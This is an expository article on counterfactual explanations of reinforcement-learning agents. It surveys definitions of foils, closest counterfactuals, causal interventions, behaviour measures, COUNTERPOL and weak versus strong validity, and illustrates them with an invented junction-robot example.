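# Counterfactual explanations of reinforcement-learning agents: definitions, strength and what each kind allows one to claim

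## What is a counterfactual explanation?

A counterfactual explanation of a decision names a change in the circumstances that would have led to a different decision. In the usual example, a bank's software refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 a year, and the explanation is that the same person would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed explanations of this form for people affected by automated decisions, partly because people can use them without understanding how the software works.

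The loan software makes one decision, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent acts many times in a row, and its earlier actions affect the situations it meets later. Counterfactual explanations of agents therefore require more care about what changes and what stays fixed.

### Agents, states and policies

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a system, the *agent*, by trial and error. The agent interacts with an *environment*. At each time step t, the environment is in some *state* sₜ, the agent takes an *action* aₜ, and the environment moves to a new state sₜ₊₁ and returns a number, the *reward* rₜ. For a delivery robot, the state might consist of the positions of the robot and the parcels, and the reward might be 1 whenever a parcel reaches its address. The agent chooses its actions by a rule called the *policy*, written π, which is now usually a neural network. A policy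 may give a single action for each state, π(s) = a, or a probability for each action, π(a | s). A *trajectory* is the record of one run: s₀, a₀, r₀, s₁, a₁, r₁ and so on.

The standard formal model of this setting is the *Markov decision process*, which has five parts, ⟨S, A, P, R, γ⟩. S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that transition. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent is trained to find a policy with a high expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, and the agent does slightly better by finishing sooner.

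"Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. The probability of a trajectory τ is therefore a product:

p(τ) = p(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀) · P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

The policy and the environment contribute alternate factors, and a different course of events can come from either.

Many agents do not see the whole state. As Murphy notes, an agent in a maze may see only what is directly in front of it, and different places can look alike. Such an agent needs some memory of what it saw before, so an explanation that cites only the current view may leave out the cause of the action.

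### Fact and foil

The answer to "Why did the robot turn left?" depends on which alternative the questioner has in mind. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, follows earlier philosophers in reading such questions as "Why P rather than Q?", where P is the *fact*, which happened, and Q is the *foil*, which did not. One of these philosophers, Garfinkel, used the story of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who supposedly told a journalist that he robbed banks because that was where the money was. Sutton had explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the journalist presumably wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than leaving them alone.

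Fixing the foil reduces what an answer must contain. Under the philosopher Peter Lipton's "Difference Condition", an explanation of why P rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. Miller illustrates this with a program that sorts pictures of arthropods. In his simplified scheme, bees and flies both have six legs and five eyes, but a bee has four wings and a stinger, while a fly has two wings and no stinger. All the bee's features help cause the output "bee", but only the number of wings and the stinger explain why the output was "bee" rather than "fly".

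Another philosopher, Temple, objected that "Why P rather than Q?" means the same as "Why P and not Q?" Lipton disagreed, and the bee example supports him, because someone who knows only the number of wings can answer the contrastive question but could not give the full causes of the classification.

People seldom state their foils. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, studied how listeners infer them, using 200 participants and 15 short scenarios (in one, Sally opens a window in a hot room). One group picked the foil they thought a questioner had in mind. Separate groups judged what could happen next, which alternative was closest to what happened, or what could have happened instead. Judgements of what could have happened instead correlated best with the chosen foils, at 0.82, against 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what could happen next. The three kinds of judgement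 overlap heavily, so their separate contributions are hard to distinguish. Still, the result is evidence against designing software to guess the user's foil by choosing the outcome most similar to the actual one.

A foil is hypothetical. Miller distinguishes it from a *surrogate*, an event that happened on another occasion, as in "Why did the robot turn left today but right yesterday?" Answering that question means finding a difference between two recorded situations. A counterfactual explanation starts from only one recorded situation and describes a change to it under which the foil would have occurred.

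### The closest input that changes the output

The definition that most later work starts from is the one by Wachter and colleagues. A counterfactual explanation, for them, is a statement with two halves. The model returned score p because certain variables had the values v₁, v₂ and so on; had those variables had the values v₁′, v₂′ and so on, with all other variables constant, the model would have returned p′. Any decision has a great many true statements of this kind, since the applicant on £30,000 would presumably also have got the loan on £1 million. The ideal one therefore alters the input as little as possible. If f is the model, x the actual input, y′ the output of interest and d a measure of distance, the task is to

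minimise d(x, x′) over all inputs x′, subject to f(x′) = y′.

In practice they search for the x′ that minimises λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′). The first term penalises distance from the target output y′, and the second penalises distance from the actual input x. Keeping the model fixed, they increase the weight λ in steps until the output is close enough to y′. Because the search can get stuck in a local minimum, they run it from several random starting points, and the different solutions can serve as alternative explanations of the same decision.

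The choice of d can greatly affect the explanation. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score. For one student, with a grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39, the predicted grade was a little above the mean, and they looked for the closest input with a prediction exactly at the mean. Using plain squared distance, they first got a race value of 0.3, although the data contain only 0 and 1. When they restricted race to those two values, they got a grade average of 1.5 and an exam score of 38.4. After they rescaled each variable by its spread in the data, they got a grade average of 3.0 and an exam score of 34. The change of distance thus moved most of the difference from the grade average to the exam score, for the same student and network. As a default, they suggest adding up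 the changes in each variable, |xₖ − xₖ′|, each divided by that variable's median absolute deviation (a measure of spread that outliers barely affect). This distance tends to yield explanations that change only a few variables.

The same experiment shows that a counterfactual explanation can be evidence that a decision depends on a particular fact, but not that it doesn't. If the closest counterfactual changes a person's race, the model's treatment of that person depends on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that the treatment is independent of race, because the explanation covers only some of the facts on which the decision depends.

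The definition seems to carry over easily to reinforcement learning, with the state in place of the input and the action in place of the output. *STACHE* (2025) defines a minimal counterfactual state this way, as the state s′ closest to the actual state s₀ for which π(s′) ≠ π(s₀). The foil is any action other than π(s₀). *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) also describes the field's methods as a search for a similar state with a different action. It adds that researchers have so far applied them only in simple settings such as grid puzzles and Atari games.

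### Interventions and counterfactuals

The definition by Wachter and colleagues holds all other variables constant and requires no knowledge of what causes what, so it can describe situations that make no sense. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an explanation that would require someone to earn a Master's degree without getting older. Working out what else would have changed requires a causal model.

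A *structural causal model* is a set of equations, one for each variable, that fixes the variable from its causes and from random inputs. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, give a small one with three variables:

X = f₁(U₁)
Y = f₂(X, U₂)
Z = f₃(X, Y, U₃)

The U's are random inputs from outside the model, and their values determine all the other variables. An *intervention*, written do(Y = y), replaces the equation for Y with the constant y and leaves the other equations unchanged. This affects Z but not X, which comes before Y. Observing that Y = y gives evidence about X, because X is a cause of Y, but setting Y by hand does not. Murphy writes a Markov decision process in the same form, with the next state as a fixed function of the current state, the action and a noise term.

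An intervention predicts what happens in cases in general, while a *counterfactual* concerns one particular case already observed. *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned Structural Causal Models* (2023) describes computer scientist Judea Pearl's standard procedure for computing one. One first infers from the observed facts what the random inputs probably were in this case, then replaces the equation, as in an intervention, and finally computes the outcome from the altered equations and the inferred inputs.

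An experiment by Déletang and colleagues illustrates the difference. An agent faces two identical rooms, each with a red and a green pill. One of two gates opens at random, and the agent goes in and takes a pill. Half the agents seek red pills and half seek green ones. If an experimenter opens the right gate for an agent of unknown type, the probability that it takes a red pill is 0.5, since the gate has no bearing on the type. Now suppose the left gate was open and the agent took a red pill. In their model, the probability that this same agent would have taken a red pill had the right gate been open is 0.992. Both probabilities involve the same change to the gate, but the second also takes into account what the agent did, which makes it almost certain that the agent seeks red pills.

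They needed a population of known agents for this calculation because they assumed that the analyst had a single recorded run and could not repeat it. If the agent and its environment were in a simulator, the analyst could reset the run, open the other gate and watch what the agent did.

### A robot at a junction

An invented example, small enough to check by hand, will be useful from here on. A robot comes to a junction. It goes left if the lamp is green, or if the parcel is on the left and the door is open; otherwise it goes right. That gives eight possible situations:

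| Lamp | Parcel | Door | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| green | left | open | left |
| green | left | closed | left |
| green | right | open | left |
| green | right | closed | left |
| red | left | open | left |
| red | left | closed | right |
| red | right | open | right |
| red | right | closed | right |

Suppose the lamp is green, the parcel is on the right and the door is closed. The robot goes left, and someone asks why it did not go right. Moving the parcel alone or opening the door alone does not change the action, but turning the lamp red makes the robot go right. If distance is the number of variables changed, the closest counterfactual state is the one where only the lamp is different. The explanation is that the robot went left because the lamp was green, and that it would have gone right if the lamp had been red and the parcel and door unchanged. In causal notation, the change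 is do(lamp = red).

This claim is about one situation. The explanation is strong if the claim also holds for other positions of the parcel and the door, and weak if it doesn't. The parcel and the door are still relevant to the robot's policy, since in the fifth row of the table, where the lamp is red, the robot goes left because of them.

### Acting over time

The junction example has so far left out how the agent got there. A real agent reaches a state through its earlier actions, and Gajcin and Dusparic argue that this breaks the analogy with one-step decisions. In one of their illustrations, an agent moves right partly because it picked up a blue key some steps earlier and partly because it is now heading for the blue lock.

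A related difficulty arises when the junction robot's own earlier actions affected its situation. Suppose the robot had put the parcel on the right two minutes before. "Had the parcel been on the left" might mean that somebody moves the parcel at the last moment and changes nothing else. Or it might mean that the robot had put it on the left in the first place, in which case it might have reached the junction later and found the lamp red. The question is ambiguous, and the two readings can give different answers.

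When a run involves chance, the analyst also has to choose whether to keep the chance events the same in the rerun. If the robot's wheels sometimes slip, a rerun with one thing altered may end differently because of the alteration or because of a slip. Déletang and colleagues handle this in their simulator with a random seed, a number that fixes all the chance events in a run. Altering the state while keeping the seed, which is possible only in a simulator, gives a new branch of the same run, while a new seed gives a new run.

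How close a counterfactual is to the actual state depends on how distance is measured. In an interview, AIhub's *Counterfactual explanations for reinforcement learning* (2022), Gajcin gives the example of asking a chess program when a certain rook move would have been best. A search over positions finds one that differs from the actual position by only a few displaced pieces, but no sequence of legal moves leads from one to the other. Wachter and colleagues had earlier found a similar problem with images, where a change too slight for people to notice can flip a classifier's output, apparently because the altered image lies just outside the space of real ones. They concluded that whether a counterfactual is possible matters at least as much as how close it is.

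Gajcin and Dusparic want measures of closeness for agents to account for time as well as features. Other researchers compare whole paths. *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (2025) describes work that defines a counterfactual explanation as a path that differs from the actual one in at most k actions. Every change is then one the agent could have made itself, so these explanations can't include a change to the junction robot's lamp, which none of the robot's actions control.

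## What can be explained about an agent that acts over time, and by what?

Every counterfactual explanation of an agent has an explanation target, the thing someone wants explained, and an explanation source, the kind of thing the explanation cites (terms from *BXRL*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026). In the junction example, the target was the robot going left rather than right, and the source was a feature of the state, the colour of the lamp. Someone might instead want to know why the robot took its whole route, or why it keeps turning left at junctions, and the answer might cite its destination or something it did earlier. Published definitions differ mainly in the targets and sources they allow.

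### Five sources and three targets

In the definition by Wachter and colleagues, some variables change and a score changes with them. Gajcin and Dusparic argue that the usual choices for agents, state features as the variables and a single action as the score, are both too narrow. A passenger in a self-driving car is unlikely to ask why the steering angle changed slightly, but may well ask why the car took this road. They therefore let the score be an action, a plan or a whole policy. For the variables, they take five influences on an agent's decisions from a causal model by Dazeley and colleagues. Each one yields its own counterfactual question:

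| Source | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| State features | The agent chose a in a state with features f₁, …, fₖ. Which other values would have led it to choose a′? | The lamp at the junction |
| Goal | The agent chose a while following goal G. Under which goal G′ would it have chosen a′? | A taxi takes a detour to collect a second passenger. Had its goal been to deliver the first, it would have taken the short route. |
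| Objective | The agent chose a while preferring objective O. Under which preference O′ would it have chosen a′? | A car does not slow down and hits the car in front. Had it preferred safety to speed, it would have slowed. |
| Outside event | The agent chose a under unexpected event E. Under which event E′ would it have chosen a′? | A car takes the long way round. Had the short road not been blocked, it would have taken that. |
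| Expectation | Had the expectations on the agent been different, would it have decided the same? | A law or social convention keeps an agent from the most direct way to its goal. |

An agent completes a goal but trades off objectives, such as speed, safety and fuel use, against each other. Each source has three possible scores, which gives fifteen kinds of explanation. According to Gajcin and Dusparic, state features may be enough in a deterministic game with one known goal, but not in most real tasks.

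Defining these questions does not settle how to answer them. For state features, an analyst can feed the policy an altered state and see what it does. The same works for a goal if the goal is one of the policy's inputs, as a destination is for a taxi. But many agents learn a single goal through their rewards, so they have no goal input to alter. For them, "had the agent followed a different goal" would have to refer to another agent trained on different rewards, which might also differ from the original in many other ways.

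The sources also overlap. A blocked road is an outside event, but a car that reacts to it must have perceived it, so the blockage is a state feature as well. Gajcin and Dusparic consider each source separately and set aside the causal links between sources in the model by Dazeley and colleagues. There is no common scale for comparing a change of goal with a change of one state feature. Gajcin and Dusparic note that these changes may take different amounts of effort and that a measure of how much an explanation changes should reflect this, but they do not supply one.

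### Reasons and counterfactuals

*Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) formally defines explanations for robots that run on hand-built decision structures. The query why(A, B) means "why does the fact A hold and not the foil B?", where A and B concern the same variables and cannot both be true. The answer is a pair ⟨R, C⟩. The *reason set* R contains true statements that explain A. The *counterfactual set* C contains pairs of statements (J, K), where J would make K true and K implies B. Each J must contradict one of the reasons in R.

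In one example, a robot running a memory exercise ends the task, although a caregiver expected it to repeat the sequence of symbols. The reason is that the user's frustration was 0.8. The counterfactual is that the robot would have repeated the sequence if frustration had been 0.7 or lower.

The definition also fits the junction robot. Suppose the lamp is green, the parcel is on the left and the door is open. The robot goes left, and the query is why(left, right). No single change makes it go right, since with a red lamp it still goes left for the sake of the parcel. Two double changes work:

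- R = {lamp green, parcel left}, J = {lamp red, parcel right}, K = {robot goes right}
- R = {lamp green, door open}, J = {lamp red, door closed}, K = {robot goes right}

Love and colleagues return all the explanations that use the smallest sufficient number of variables, so their method would give both.

Love and colleagues designed the method for *behaviour trees*, which control a robot by sending a signal from the root down to the leaves. Each leaf checks a condition or performs an action, then returns success, failure or "running". A sequence node runs its children from left to right and stops if one fails, while a fallback node stops when one succeeds. In a small tree they work through, a sequence has a condition leaf L₀, which succeeds if a variable X is true, followed by an action leaf L₁. X is false, so L₀ fails and L₁ never runs.

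If the query is why L₀ failed rather than succeeded, four changes need testing. Three stop L₀, or a node above it, from running, so L₀ returns "invalid" instead of the foil, success. Only setting X to true makes L₀ succeed, so the only explanation is that X was false. With the looser foil "anything but failure", all four changes would count. If the query is why L₁ did not run, there are two explanations, that L₀ failed and that X was false. They are compatible, since L₀ failed because X was false.

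An explanation can also draw on earlier passes through the tree. Love and colleagues store the values of all variables each time a node runs, and their causal model has a separate variable for each stage of a pass. A user who learns that X was false can ask why, and the answer may be something the robot did on an earlier pass. The method assumes every node is deterministic. It also tests J only with the rest of the recorded situation in place, so the claim about frustration holds for that occasion and might fail for another user.

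### The nearest alternative plan

*Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (Belle, 2025) explains an outcome by the agent's actions. Suppose a sequence of actions δ leads to an outcome φ. A counterfactual explanation is another sequence δ′ that the agent could have executed, that leads to not-φ, and whose distance from δ is minimal.

In Belle's example, a robot can pick up, drop and quench objects. Quenching cools an object rapidly and makes it fragile, and a fragile object breaks when dropped. The robot picks up a sturdy block and drops it, and the block does not break. The nearest plan in which the block breaks is to pick it up, quench it and drop it. Belle first measures distance by the difference in the number of actions, which is 1 here. He then considers the difference in the number of properties the actions involve, such as being held or being fragile. Minimising only this second difference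 would allow unnecessary actions, such as first picking up and dropping another object, so he minimises both differences together.

These distances can give a poor answer to the reverse question. Suppose the robot picked up the block, quenched it and dropped it, and someone asks how the block could have survived. The obvious answer is that the robot could have skipped the quenching. But a plan to pick up, quench and drop a glass, without touching the block, has the same number of actions and involves the same properties. Both measures compare totals and ignore which objects the robot handles, so they put this plan at distance 0 from the original, closer than the obvious answer. Belle acknowledges that the right distance may depend on the application.

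A more discriminating distance is the number of time steps at which the action differs, which the path definition limits to k. In *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021), the task is to find the best alternative within that limit. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) instead fixes a required value λ, and the task is to find the policy that changes the fewest actions and still reaches λ in the worst case that the model allows.

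All these definitions concern explanations of outcomes. The block would have broken if the robot had quenched it, but this fact about the block does not explain why the robot did not quench it. An explanation of why the agent chose its actions has to come from a different source.

Belle supplies one such source, the agent's knowledge. Suppose the robot drops an object without knowing that it is made of glass. The object breaks, but the robot does not know this. One explanation is a missing action, since the robot could have checked the material first. Another is a missing fact: if the robot had known that the object was glass, it would have known that the object broke. Belle defines this second kind of explanation as the smallest addition to the agent's beliefs that would have let it know the outcome.

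A definition based on alternative plans also needs an original plan to modify, and sometimes there is none. In an example from *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning*, a truck and its goods are at a depot, but the driver is at a coffee shop and cannot walk to the depot, so no plan can deliver the goods. The paper proposes changing the planning problem instead, by altering its initial state, actions or goal as little as possible. If the driver starts at the depot, a six-step plan delivers everything.

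The definition has an *existential* version, which requires at least one valid plan to have the desired property, and a *universal* version, which requires every valid plan to have it. For example, adding "the truck is at the depot" to the goal ensures that every valid plan ends with the truck back at the depot.

### Recurring behaviour

Actions, plans and outcomes are single events, but the puzzling thing about an agent is often a habit. Rachum and colleagues cite a swarm of grocery-picking warehouse robots, three of which collided and caused a large fire. Observers had seen the robots "play chicken", driving at each other at high speed and swerving at the last moment. The habit needed fixing, but an explanation of that one collision might depend on details of the day.

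One definition of behaviour starts from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who held that to be a smoker is to be likely to fill, light and draw on a pipe in certain conditions. On this definition, a behaviour consists of actions that the agent tends to choose, recurs across many runs, comes in degrees and has a limited scope. Playing chicken has all four properties. The robots speed up, they do so in separate incidents and can do it more or less often, and it matters only when they are moving towards something they might hit.

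They then pooled the categories of three earlier surveys into five explanation targets and counted the surveyed papers under each:

| Target | Example question | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Why did the agent choose action a at step 82 of run 137? | 105 |
| Trajectory | Which steps of run 137 were critical for the outcome? | 11 |
| Policy | How does the agent decide in general? | 192 |
| Objective | What is the agent trying to achieve? | 3 |
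| Learning | Why did the policy develop as it did? | 17 |

The counts involve some judgement, because many papers don't state explicitly what they explain and the field has no standard classification. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025), one of the three surveys, sorts more than 250 papers into only three groups, for policies, sequences and actions. Still, the imbalance is large, with nine in ten of the counted papers explaining either one action or the whole policy.

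Rachum and colleagues argue that none of the five fits a behaviour. Actions and trajectories are too narrow because they belong to a single run. A policy is too broad because it also covers everything the warehouse robots do well, such as stacking boxes. Work on objectives and learning is not primarily about the agent's actions.

Their clearest case is an imaginary music service that plays *The Final Countdown* for 10% of requests. The song may be a reasonable choice each time, so there is nothing to explain about any one action, but it is strange that the service plays it so often.

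### A behaviour as a number

Rachum and colleagues define a *behaviour measure* as any function m that assigns a real number to each policy:

m: Π → ℝ

Here Π is the set of policies, and a larger m(π) means that π shows the behaviour more strongly. The idea is adapted from evolutionary computation, where researchers describe policies by such numbers to search for varied policies. The question "Why does the agent do this?" then becomes "Why is m(π) high?"

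For tailgating by a self-driving car, they suggest

m(π) = average of 1 − π(slower | o) over a set of observations o,

where in every observation the car is close behind another. Take four such observations, with invented numbers:

| Observation | Probability of "slower" | 1 − probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The average of the last column is 0.5, so m(π) = 0.5. The formula counts every action except slowing down, so a car that always slowed down would score 0, and a car that always changed lanes would score 1 even though it would not be tailgating. Even for a simple behaviour like tailgating, the measure needs checking against what people mean by the word.

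Contrastive questions fit the same form. We can ask why an agent prefers action a to action b given observation o by setting m(π) = π(a | o) − π(b | o). We can ask why it does a in one situation but not in another by setting m(π) to the probability of a in the first situation minus its probability in the second. For example, when the parcel is on the right and the door is closed, the junction robot goes left with probability 1 if the lamp is green and 0 if it is red, so the second measure is 1.

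Rachum and colleagues hold that their definition satisfies the four properties of behaviour, but the formula alone does not guarantee them. A function that assigns the number 7 to every policy also fits the formula, because it maps policies to real numbers. Whoever chooses m has to ensure that the properties hold.

A behaviour measure m specifies what is to be explained, but not what explains it. Rachum and colleagues describe how three existing methods could be adapted to explain a high value of m, though they have not yet implemented any of the adaptations. The first would identify the training experiences that pushed m up, the second the observed features that contribute most to it, and the third, COUNTERPOL, a change to the policy.

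### The smallest change to a policy

Deshmukh, Srivatsan and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL*, designed COUNTERPOL to explain an agent's level of performance. Given a policy π₀, they look for the smallest change that would bring its expected return J to a chosen level R_target. They minimise, over policies π,

|J(π) − R_target| + k · D_KL(π₀ ‖ π).

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if the two policies give every action the same probability and grows as they differ more. The constant k sets its weight. The formula has the same form as the one by Wachter and colleagues, with a policy in place of an input.

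Deshmukh and colleagues start with a copy of π₀, run it for a few episodes (usually ten) and average the returns. If the average is close enough to the target, they stop. Otherwise they adjust the network's weights slightly to move the return towards the target, while the divergence term pulls the policy back towards π₀. This pull can keep the policy from reaching a distant target, so after every few adjustments they make the current policy the new reference point.

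In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the starting policy had an average return of 235.6. Targets of 50, 250 and 450 led to policies with returns of 48.6, 245.0 and 450.6. The target of 250, the closest to the starting return, took about 10 changes of reference point, and the other two took around 300 each.

The explanation comes from comparing the new policy with the old one. In a simulated moon landing, the original agent started slowly, then fell fast and landed near the right-hand flag. A version with a higher target return descended evenly and landed between the flags, while a version with a lower target fell freely and landed outside them. In a walking task, the original agent walked kneeling on its right leg. The version with a higher target walked upright, and the one with a lower target knelt more.

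The moving reference point weakens the claim that the change is minimal. The divergence term measures the distance from a recent policy rather than from π₀, so the final policy is not guaranteed to be the closest one to π₀ with the target return.

Deshmukh and colleagues prove a result that supports the same point. If R_target is the highest possible return, J can't exceed it, so |J − R_target| equals R_target − J. Since R_target is a constant, minimising the whole expression is then the same as maximising J − k · D_KL. That is the objective of trust-region methods, a standard family of training algorithms that limit how much the policy changes at each step. Deshmukh and colleagues present this equivalence as a new way to understand those methods, but it also means that, for this target, the counterfactual policy is what further ordinary training would produce.

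To aim COUNTERPOL at a behaviour, Rachum and colleagues replace the return J(π) with m(π) and the target return with a target level m*:

minimise |m(π) − m*| + k · D_KL(π₀ ‖ π).

In the tailgating example, bringing m down from 0.5 to 0.4 means raising the average probability of slowing down from 0.5 to 0.6. One way is to add 0.1 in each of the four situations. Another is to add 0.4 in the fourth situation, where the car almost never slows, and leave the other three unchanged. If the remaining actions keep their relative proportions, the average divergence is about 0.03 for the first policy and 0.09 for the second, so the method would spread the change across the situations.

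The divergence here favours many small changes over a few large ones, unlike the distance that Wachter and colleagues recommend, so the explanations are longer. The reader might have preferred an explanation that mentioned only the fourth situation.

Rachum and colleagues note that this version requires no new runs of the agent, because m depends only on the policy's probabilities. Computing the divergence term still requires choosing a set of situations to average over, and that choice also affects which policy counts as closest.

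### What a behaviour measure leaves out

The measures Rachum and colleagues propose do not depend on the consequences of the agent's actions. If the road ices over and the car cannot sense it, m(π) stays at 0.5 while crashes become more frequent. In their own driving example, they trained an agent in a highway simulator and picked six observations in which it steered left, steered right or sped up and then crashed two steps later. Their collision measure is the average probability of those actions in those six observations. A policy that avoids all six mistakes but crashes elsewhere would score 0.

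They exclude consequences on purpose, so that they can evaluate m without running the agent, avoid noise from chance events, and calculate how m changes with each weight in the network. The formula does not require excluding them. In a fixed environment, the expected number of crashes is also a function of the policy, and they describe expected return as a measure over policies. An analyst who cares mainly about harm could use the crash rate as m and accept the extra computation and noise.

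The value of m also depends on which observations the analyst chooses. For the same policy, m would be 0.25 with only the first two observations in the tailgating table and 0.75 with only the last two. Rachum and colleagues say this choice can be very difficult and give overtaking as an example. One policy may change lanes 20 metres behind the other car and another at 10 metres. Both overtake, but a measure based on the 20-metre observation gives the second policy a low score.

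A policy may also behave arbitrarily in situations it never reaches, so a measure that includes them can pick up behaviour that would never occur. Overtaking also takes several actions at different moments, which the measure has to combine. The paper suggests possible remedies from neighbouring fields, such as reweighting the observations to a common distribution, but does not test them on behaviour measures.

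## What separates a weak counterfactual explanation from a strong one?

The strength of a counterfactual explanation, like the value of a behaviour measure, depends on which situations the analyst includes. In the junction example, an explanation counted as strong if it also held for other positions of the parcel and the door, but that description does not specify how many other positions it must hold for.

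Weak and strong explanations of agents have no standard definitions. Several authors use one or both words, but for different distinctions. *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2025) comes closest to a definition by name, defining "weak counterfactual explainability" for multi-agent systems. The term concerns what an agent can know about its own case, and it has no counterpart called "strong".

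The following pair of definitions is a synthesis and does not come from any one author. Divide a situation into the part x that the explanation changes and the rest, z. For a policy π that gives one action per situation, changing x to x′ is

- a weak explanation if π(x′, z) ≠ π(x, z), with z as it was in the observed case;
- a strong explanation over a range R if π(x′, z′) ≠ π(x, z′) for every z′ in R, where R contains the observed z and at least one alternative.

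If the policy chooses at random, the comparison has to be between probabilities.

Suppose the lamp is green, the parcel is on the left and the door is closed, so the junction robot goes left. Two possible changes have these effects:

| Change | Door closed (actual) | Door open |
|---|---|---|
| None | left | left |
| Lamp red | right | left |
| Lamp red, parcel right | right | right |

Turning the lamp red changes the robot's action in the actual case, but not if the door is also open, because the robot then goes left because of the parcel. This explanation is therefore only weak over door positions. Turning the lamp red and moving the parcel to the right changes the action whether the door is open or closed, so this explanation is strong over door positions.

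The lamp alone gives a strong explanation over a different range. As long as the door stays closed, turning the lamp red changes the action wherever the parcel is. Calling an explanation "strong" therefore means little without specifying the range.

### Weak and strong validity

Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, define two grades for classifiers, programs that assign each input to one of several classes. For them, an explanation E is a set of feature values, such as "lamp red". Let κ(x) be the class of the actual input x, and let x↓E be the input that results from replacing the old values with those in E. Then E has

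- weak validity if κ(x↓E) ≠ κ(x);
- strong validity if κ(y) ≠ κ(x) for every input y that contains E.

Strong validity implies weak validity, because x↓E is one of the inputs that contain E. A deterministic policy is a classifier whose classes are actions, so both definitions apply to an agent's choice in a single state. In the case above, "lamp red" has only weak validity, while "lamp red, parcel right" has strong validity.

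Their example is a program that decides where to take a friend, based on the temperature and the friend's favourite activity. On a freezing day with a friend who likes reading, it picks the cinema. Had the friend liked skiing, it would have picked the mountain. But it also picks the cinema for a skier on a mild day, so "likes skiing" has only weak validity. "Hot" has strong validity, because the program always picks the beach on hot days.

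Amgoud and Cooper find that nearly all existing methods guarantee only weak validity, including those that search for the closest input with a different output. A closest counterfactual may hold more widely, but its definition does not require it to.

Strong validity guarantees a different action, but not that the change caused it. Suppose the lamp is red, the parcel is on the left and the door is open, so the robot goes left. The set "lamp red, door closed" has strong validity because the robot goes right whether the parcel is on the left or the right. But with the parcel on the right, the robot would go right even if the door were open, so closing the door would not change its action. Strong validity is enough for someone who wants to send the robot right, but finding out what the robot responds to also requires comparing its actions with and without the change. The working definition above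 therefore compares π(x′, z′) with π(x, z′).

These explanations all cite *sufficient* reasons, new values that would have led to a different decision. Amgoud and Cooper also define *necessary* reasons, which are features already present whose absence would have changed the decision. For the junction robot, a red lamp is necessary for going right, since the robot never goes right on green. A green lamp is sufficient for going left but not necessary, because the parcel and the open door can produce the same action. These claims are about the whole policy. A local necessary reason concerns one situation, and every other value of the cited feature must change the decision. If the lamp could also be amber, a green lamp would be a local necessary reason for going left only if the robot would have gone right on both red and amber. Such an explanation can be short, because "had the lamp not been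 green" covers all the alternatives.

### When no strong explanation exists

Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can meet all three of these conditions: it always returns an explanation, it cites only values that differ from the actual ones, and its explanations have strong validity.

The junction robot shows how a decision can have a weak explanation but no strong one. Suppose the lamp is green, the parcel is on the right and the door is closed, and the robot goes left. An explanation may use any combination of "lamp red", "parcel left" and "door open", the values that differ from the actual ones. But when all three hold, the robot still goes left. That situation includes every combination, so none of them guarantees a right turn. "Lamp red" is still a weak explanation, because changing only the lamp makes the robot go right.

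One solution is to let the explanation include features that keep their actual values. "Lamp red, door closed" has strong validity here. It means that the robot would have gone right if the lamp had been red and the door had still been closed. If explanations may include actual values, one with strong validity always exists, although in the worst case it has to specify the whole situation.

### What must stay the same

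A classifier accepts any combination of feature values, but in the world one variable often affects another. Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, grades explanations by what they assume about such effects ("XAI" stands for explainable artificial intelligence). In a simplified version of his main example, a bank grants a loan if

income + 5 × savings > 225,000,

and an applicant's savings are 0.3 × income + initial deposit.

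Beckers defines three grades of sufficiency. Setting some variables X to the values x is

- *weakly sufficient* for an outcome if it produces the outcome in every context (every setting of the outside inputs), provided nobody intervenes on anything else;
- *directly sufficient* if it produces the outcome whatever values anyone gives to all the other variables;
- *strongly sufficient along N*, where N is a set of variables that includes the outcome, if it fixes the value of everything in N whatever values anyone gives to the variables outside X and N.

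N contains the variables that carry the effect from X to the outcome. The explanation holds only if nobody interferes with them.

Savings of 45,001 are directly sufficient for the loan, since five times that amount exceeds 225,000 even with no income. An income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000 lead to savings of 40,000 and a total of 250,000, so they are weakly sufficient but not directly sufficient. An applicant who hears that this income and deposit are enough might spend 20,000 of the savings, and the bank would then refuse the loan. Beckers proposes including the savings in N, so that the applicant knows not to spend them.

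Direct sufficiency implies strong sufficiency, which implies weak sufficiency, so strong sufficiency is the middle grade despite its name. Even Beckers's weak sufficiency must hold in every context, whereas Amgoud and Cooper's weak validity concerns one input.

The change that a counterfactual explanation recommends can depend on which variables are held fixed. Suppose an applicant has an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000, and their total of 200,000 is too low. If the savings stay fixed, the applicant needs an income of just over 100,000. If the savings grow with income, as they do in the model, just over 85,000 is enough. The definition by Wachter and colleagues gives the higher figure because it holds all other variables constant. The lower figure is the better guide for someone about to ask for a raise, unless they plan to spend the extra savings.

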